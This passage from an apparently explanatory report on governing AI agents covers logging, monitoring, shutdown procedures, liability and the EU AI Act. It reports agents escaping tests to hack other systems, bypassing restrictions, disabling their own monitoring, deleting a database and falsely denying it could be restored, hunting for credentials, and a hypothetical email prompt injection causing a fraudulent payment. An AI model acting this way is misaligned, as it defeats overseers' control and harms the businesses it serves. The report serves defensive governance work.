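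AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. It is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI had already taken another internal model offline for a time to build new safeguards, after the model got around restrictions to finish its work (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*). OpenAI now monitors every evaluation of its most capable models.

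An ordinary company's tests are less dangerous, but a test of the invoice agent could still email real suppliers or pay them. The test environment therefore needs dummy accounts and credentials that don't work anywhere else. It should also block outside connections by default, and somebody should be ready to stop the test.

### What a log must hold

After a wrong payment, an investigator needs to reconstruct the action without relying on anyone's memory. For an invented payment of 4,180 dollars, the log might contain:

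| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Who asked?** | The finance manager's standing instruction, in its exact words |
| **Which agent acted?** | The payment agent, with its model version and settings |
| **What authority did it use?** | This month's token and the single-use token for this payment |
| **What did it rely on?** | The form, purchase order and delivery record as they stood at that moment |
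| **What did a person approve?** | The reviewer's name, the time and the facts on the screen |
| **What changed?** | The unpaid balance before and after, and the bank's reference number |

The fourth entry is easy to overlook. If the log contains only an order number and an employee corrects the order a week later, a reasonable decision by the agent may look like an error.

The log should also include refused actions. Terminal 3's payroll system, for example, records each step its agent takes, including those the hardware blocks. An agent that tries five times to open a file it isn't allowed to read has done no damage, but someone should find out why it keeps trying.

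The harness and the affected systems should write these entries, because an agent's own report can be wrong. Replit's agent wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the database it had deleted. IMDA advises making records of failures impossible to delete. An agent also needs its own login, so that the log distinguishes its actions from its user's. Bird's agent used his gym login, so the gym's records might show only that Bird had cancelled a stranger's place.

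### What monitoring can catch in time

Monitoring is meant to prevent or limit damage, while logs help people explain an action afterwards. IMDA suggests alerts with fixed triggers, such as an agent attempting unauthorised access or repeating a tool call too often within a set time. Statistical software can look for unusual patterns, and other agents can watch for inconsistencies. Each kind of alert needs a planned response. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious alert should pause the agent until a person has reviewed it.

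Whether an alert comes in time depends on how quickly the harm happens. In AISI's incident, staff ended the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. A response that fast would be soon enough to stop the invoice company's payments, which are held for a working day, but might be just too late for its emails, which are held for an hour. If an agent has already disclosed confidential data, an alert can only help the company limit the consequences. Monitoring therefore works best for actions that are held first, or for harms that take several steps.

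The World Economic Forum also recommends watching for an agent that gathers unusual amounts of data or credentials, or tries to influence what its supervisors see. These signs can appear before any damage, but they can have innocent explanations. An agent might, for example, read far more records than usual at the end of each quarter because the accountants have asked for a report.

Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this reasoning may become less informative. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working but solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI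 still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A company can rely less on written reasoning by monitoring the effects of an agent's actions, such as money leaving an account.

Monitoring can have gaps even at the companies that build the models. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had launched work with monitoring switched off. It updated Auto-review to block such attempts (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026)).

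### How to stop an agent

Closing the chat window may leave an agent's tool calls, subagents and scheduled jobs running. Stopping the agent properly means stopping all of these, and the best order depends on what has gone wrong.

If the agent has probably made a mistake, the operator should pause it first. The harness lets the current tool call finish but starts no new ones. The credentials still work, so ordinary software can cancel a booking for a trip that was only partly arranged. If someone may have hijacked the agent, the operator should revoke its credentials first and accept that some work will remain half done. The bank and other services have to enforce the revocation, because a hijacked harness could ignore it. The operator must then stop the agent as well, because an agent that only loses its credential may look for another, as PocketOS's agent did when its own didn't work.

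Subagents may have their own tokens. If the company's register records which token each of these was derived from, software can revoke the orchestrator's token and every token derived from it together. The operator also has to find any scripts the agent started and any messages waiting in an outbox.

Suppose the invoice company's employee finds two held payments matched to the wrong orders. A reasonable procedure would be:

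1. **Pause both agents**, so that no new forms or payment requests appear.
2. **Freeze the hold.** About 50 payments are waiting, and they would otherwise leave at the end of their working day even though the agent has stopped.
3. **Revoke the payment tokens**, including unused single-use ones.
4. **Compare the log with the bank's records** and mark each payment as sent, cancelled or uncertain. The company asks the bank about the uncertain ones before paying anyone again.
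5. **Release or pay urgent invoices by hand** after checking them.
6. **Restart with a new token** once someone has found the cause and tested the correction.

After stopping an agent, the company should copy its settings, memory and unfinished work before anyone changes them, because a restart could erase the evidence. It shouldn't ask the stopped agent to clean up, since the agent may repeat the error that caused the problem.

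The World Economic Forum recommends naming an on-call owner who can intervene, and practising the procedure under realistic conditions. Employees must also still know how to handle invoices themselves. IMDA warns that they can lose basic skills as agents take over routine work, so the company might process one day's invoices by hand every few months. This would take some time, but it would show whether employees could still handle 50 a day.

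When a company permanently retires an agent, it has to revoke the agent's credentials, remove its automatic triggers, and give its tasks to a person or another system. An unused agent with a working payment token could still be hijacked.

### Widening an agent's authority step by step

When an agent works well, its owner may want to give it more to do. The World Economic Forum proposes keeping an authorisation record for each use of an agent, listing what the agent may do, the controls on it, the test results, the incidents and the people who approved it. Under this proposal, an agent starts with narrow permissions. Before it gets more, it has to pass a "promotion gate", a set of results agreed in advance, and the responsible people have to sign again. New tools, incidents or a change in the agent's behaviour can trigger another review, which may reduce its authority.

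MSD, the pharmaceutical company that confines vendors' agents to their own systems, has five levels of agency, which take into account an agent's permissions, the data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the middle levels go through an established impact assessment. For the highest levels, MSD requires technical measures beyond monitoring. It is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and plans to have this in place before it enables the higher levels. This order is sensible because it makes extra autonomy depend on a control as well as on good behaviour.

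Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding agents gradually. In October 2025 it gave two agents to its own employees only, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools through MCP. Meanwhile, it set up central logging and an approved way to connect the agents to outside tools. It then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. Changing the users, tools and systems all at once would have made it harder to tell which change had caused a new problem.

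A promotion gate has the same weakness as a trust score if the agent's clean record comes mostly from easy tasks. Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices without an error, and 20 of them are disputed. The 3/*n* rule supports a failure rate below about 0.3% for that mix. With only 20 disputed invoices in the record, the agent's failure rate on disputed invoices could still be as high as about 14%.

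The agent's record may also depend on the controls. If an employee corrected eight payments before the company sent them, the company's records might show no wrong payments, even though the agent made eight errors. To decide whether the employee can stop checking, the company has to count every correction and every blocked payment as a failure by the agent. The count would still omit errors that nobody has found yet.

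An agent that often fails on routine invoices is unlikely to do well on disputes, so it is reasonable to require a good record on routine invoices before trying it on harder work under supervision. Evidence that it can do the harder work unsupervised has to come from that work. The company could have the agent draft a decision on each disputed invoice while an employee, without seeing the draft, makes the real one. If there were 100 disputes a month and the employee's decisions were reliable, three months without an agent error would support an error rate below 1%. With one error, the trial would have to run for nearly five months to support the same rate.

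The company can narrow the agent's authority before it has that much evidence. One unexplained payment is enough reason to require approval for similar ones while someone investigates, since a false alarm would mean only a few days of extra reviews.

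## Who answers for an agent's actions

Once investigators know why a payment went wrong, somebody still has to bear the loss. Suppose the invented invoice company had left its agent with all its original permissions, including the right to change bank details. Hidden text in an email leads the agent to replace a supplier's account number with a fraudster's, and the agent then requests a $40,000 payment. A clerk clicks "approve", and the fraudster withdraws the money before anyone notices.

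Liability law determines who pays after an agent causes harm. Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, requires precautions in advance and lets an authority fine companies that neglect them. Most documents on governing agents are voluntary guidance. No authority can fine a company for ignoring guidance, though a court may consult it when deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

### Contract, agency and product liability

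Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, only a person or organisation can be an agent in the legal sense, so an AI agent is not one. Software cannot owe duties to an employer or pay damages as a human agent can, so courts look to whoever built or used it. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity reasoned similarly when it treated the shopping assistant as the user's tool.

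Contract law also holds the owner to what the software does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what either did. The supplier's agent that offered a 2% discount could therefore bind the supplier. If it had offered 98%, the buyer should have suspected an error, and a court would be less likely to enforce the deal. The Act gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program that offered no chance to correct it. But the owner of a program that makes a mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps unless the other side had reason to notice the error.

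A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

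The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that made a false statement and took no other action. But the reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked, so it should apply equally to an agent's written promises, such as when an agent wrongly confirmed an insurance feature to a customer.

A California law, AB 316, bars one version of the airline's argument. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove that the defendant is liable, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that somebody else was partly at fault.

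Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. A new EU directive extends this to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work, and only individuals can claim. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, but the invoice company would not. US courts generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a business has to rely on its contracts.

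### Who controlled the fraudulent payment

Four parties could have prevented the loss of the 40,000 dollars, and each controlled a different part of the process:

| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | How well the model resists hidden instructions, and what it tells customers about the remaining risk | The agent's permissions |
| **Software supplier** | The harness, its default settings and the facts on the approval screen | Which permissions the company kept, and how busy the clerk was |
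| **Employer** | The agent's right to change bank details, the clerk's workload and the choice of supplier | The model's training |
| **Clerk** | Whether to approve, and whether to look beyond the screen | The screen, the number of requests and the agent's permissions |

The employer will probably bear the loss at first. Its software sent the payment and its employee approved it, so it has a weak claim against its bank. In the United States, the bank that receives a transfer can usually rely on the account number even if the name doesn't match, unless it knows of the mismatch. The employer still owes the real supplier $40,000, unless the supplier's carelessness helped the fraudster.

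The company could then try to recover money from the software supplier. It has a reasonable complaint if the approval screen showed the payee's name and the matching order but not that the bank account had changed that morning. But software contracts often cap damages, for example at one year's fees. At 500 dollars a month, that cap would limit recovery to 6,000 dollars and leave the company 34,000 dollars short. In California, AB 316 would prevent the software supplier from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the supplier could still point out that the company had let an agent that reads outsiders' emails change bank details.

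A claim against the model developer would be harder. The company may have no contract with the developer, and a known risk of prompt injection is difficult to present as a hidden defect. A claim against the clerk would seldom be worth bringing. Many legal systems restrict an employer's right to recover losses from an employee who was merely careless, though the clerk could still lose their job.

IMDA advises companies to settle such matters before they deploy an agent by checking the security, performance and data protection terms in their contracts, and to reconsider whether they can accept the risk if they find gaps. In IMDA's example of dividing responsibility within a company, PwC Singapore makes a "use case owner" accountable for the responsible use of an agent system that drafts reports and for arranging human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, the developers handle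 safeguards and monitoring, and specialists check each draft.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain its main rules on human oversight, and they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 covers design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it possible for people to:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions
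- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must also confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if a serious risk appears. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

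These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

A general-purpose agent fits this scheme badly because its use can change from one request to the next. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the Act classifies high-risk systems by their intended use and the most powerful general-purpose models by their capabilities. Paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so neither article would have required anyone to approve the fraudulent payment. If a manager asked the same agent to rank job applicants, that use would be on the list.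 A company that regularly used the agent this way could take on the provider's heavier duties, because Article 25 transfers them to anyone who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose.

Article 14 is also better suited to systems that advise than to systems that act. A recruiter can disregard a score at any time, but the power to override an agent's action is often useful only if the software pauses before carrying it out.

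Separate rules already apply to the models inside agents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that these models are used in AI agents. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

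### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's incidents, in which agents from both companies left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. As of 5 December, the Commission has announced no formal proceedings.

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before going public about the hacks, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests to both (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).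 KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and gives 24 November as the date for their replies.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

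The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that calling an escaped agent "put into service" would be a stretch. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements.

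The official's argument depends on the effects of the escape, but the exemption depends on what the company was doing. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

The Commission has two other arguments. One is that the exemption ends when a company starts using a model internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines the case for and against applying the Act to such models, and Apollo Research argues that the exemption covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external. This could matter for the Hugging Face incident. As Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, according to OpenAI's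 technical report. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had put that model to real use, not just tested it.

The other argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger because the Commission would not have to treat an accident as a product launch. But the companies could reply that Article 2(8) exempts the whole activity, including any failure to assess its risks.

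Bot Mutiny also lists a consumer-protection investigation into the companies by the US Federal Trade Commission, which has demanded documents on safety incidents. In a lawsuit on the same list, a legal nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law at Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are to come later.

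These commitments could affect how the companies supervise their own agents, though they are not specific to agents. For example, an outside auditor could check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. How useful such audits are will depend on the standards, how much access the auditors get and whether anyone outside the companies sees their findings. The Accord creates no duty for a business that only uses an agent, and it would not help the invoice company recover its money.

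### How much autonomy the guidance accepts

IMDA's framework is one of three government documents that give direct advice on using agents. The framework, which IMDA revises as the technology changes, covers four areas: limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls and helping users act responsibly. Organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, even when they buy them from someone else.

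The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries is more cautious. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until security practices and standards mature, to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. It also advises that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide when an action needs approval.

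The Australian Government's addendum to its AI technical standard requires government agencies to make a person accountable for an AI agent's decisions, maintain human oversight and be able to explain how the system decides. It also recommends that they have a layer of software to coordinate their agents, and rules for what the agents remember.

| | Singapore | Five Eyes | Australian addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
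| **Intended for** | Any organisation deploying agents | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Australian government agencies |
| **Autonomy it accepts** | Anything from approval of every action to audits afterwards, depending on risk | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | A person either approves actions or supervises and can step in |
| **Could an agent pay a 40,000-dollar invoice?** | Yes, with approval | Probably not | Yes, if a person can intervene |

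The last row is an interpretation, since none of the documents discusses this payment. The Five Eyes position is also not entirely clear. Its guidance restricts agents to low-risk tasks but also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never attempted them. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the approval rule as a safeguard in case an agent goes beyond its intended tasks.

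The documents differ partly because the agencies that wrote them have different jobs. Security agencies worry about attacks on critical systems. IMDA also wants companies to adopt agents with confidence, and it considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. For the invoice company, IMDA's approach seems workable if limits and holds keep any single loss affordable. The Five Eyes approach is safer where a mistake could cut off a city's water supply.

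The Australian addendum suggests recording a model's step-by-step reasoning to explain its decisions, but IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An organisation that has to justify a decision should therefore keep both the agent's explanation and the records the agent relied on.

### The approver who takes the blame

All three documents rely on human oversight, which critics say can protect everyone except the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the overseer to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a largely automated system fails, the nearest operator gets the blame, despite perhaps having had little control over it, while the organisation and its technology escape criticism. At the invoice company, the log would show the clerk's name beside the payment, but it might not show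 who designed the screen or decided that one person should check 50 payments a day.

The person with the least influence over an automated system's design can be the only one convicted when it kills someone, as happened after a crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against driver complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

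Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies. Green argues that people often cannot do the checks these policies expect of them, and that requiring the checks makes faulty systems look acceptable. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, lends some support to the first point. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the system.

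Defenders of human approval can reply that the law requires more than having a person click a button. Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that this person has competence, training, authority and support, so a company that overloads its reviewers could be in breach. This reply is weaker for the invoice company, because its agent is not a high-risk system. It is also hard to see how being "aware" of automation bias, in Article 14's wording, would protect a tired reviewer from it.

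A second reply is that the person accountable for an agent need not be the one who approves its actions. Under the Australian addendum, that person could be the manager who decides what the agent may do. Removing the clerk would also let through the errors that the clerk does catch. It makes more sense to keep a useful reviewer and stop treating each approval as an acceptance of responsibility for the whole system.

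It is fair to blame a reviewer only if they could see the relevant fact, had time to consider it and could refuse without being penalised for slowing the work. Blaming the clerk who approved the fraudulent payment would be unfair, because the screen did not show that the account had changed. If the screen had shown the change in red and the clerk had approved the payment in two seconds, with only ten others to check that day, the clerk would deserve some of the blame.

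The invoice company could put each person's responsibilities in writing before it turns the agent on. The finance manager, who sets the agent's limits and decides how many payments each clerk reviews, would answer for losses from the system as a whole. The clerk would answer only for ignoring a warning on the screen, and could stop any payment without proving it was wrong.
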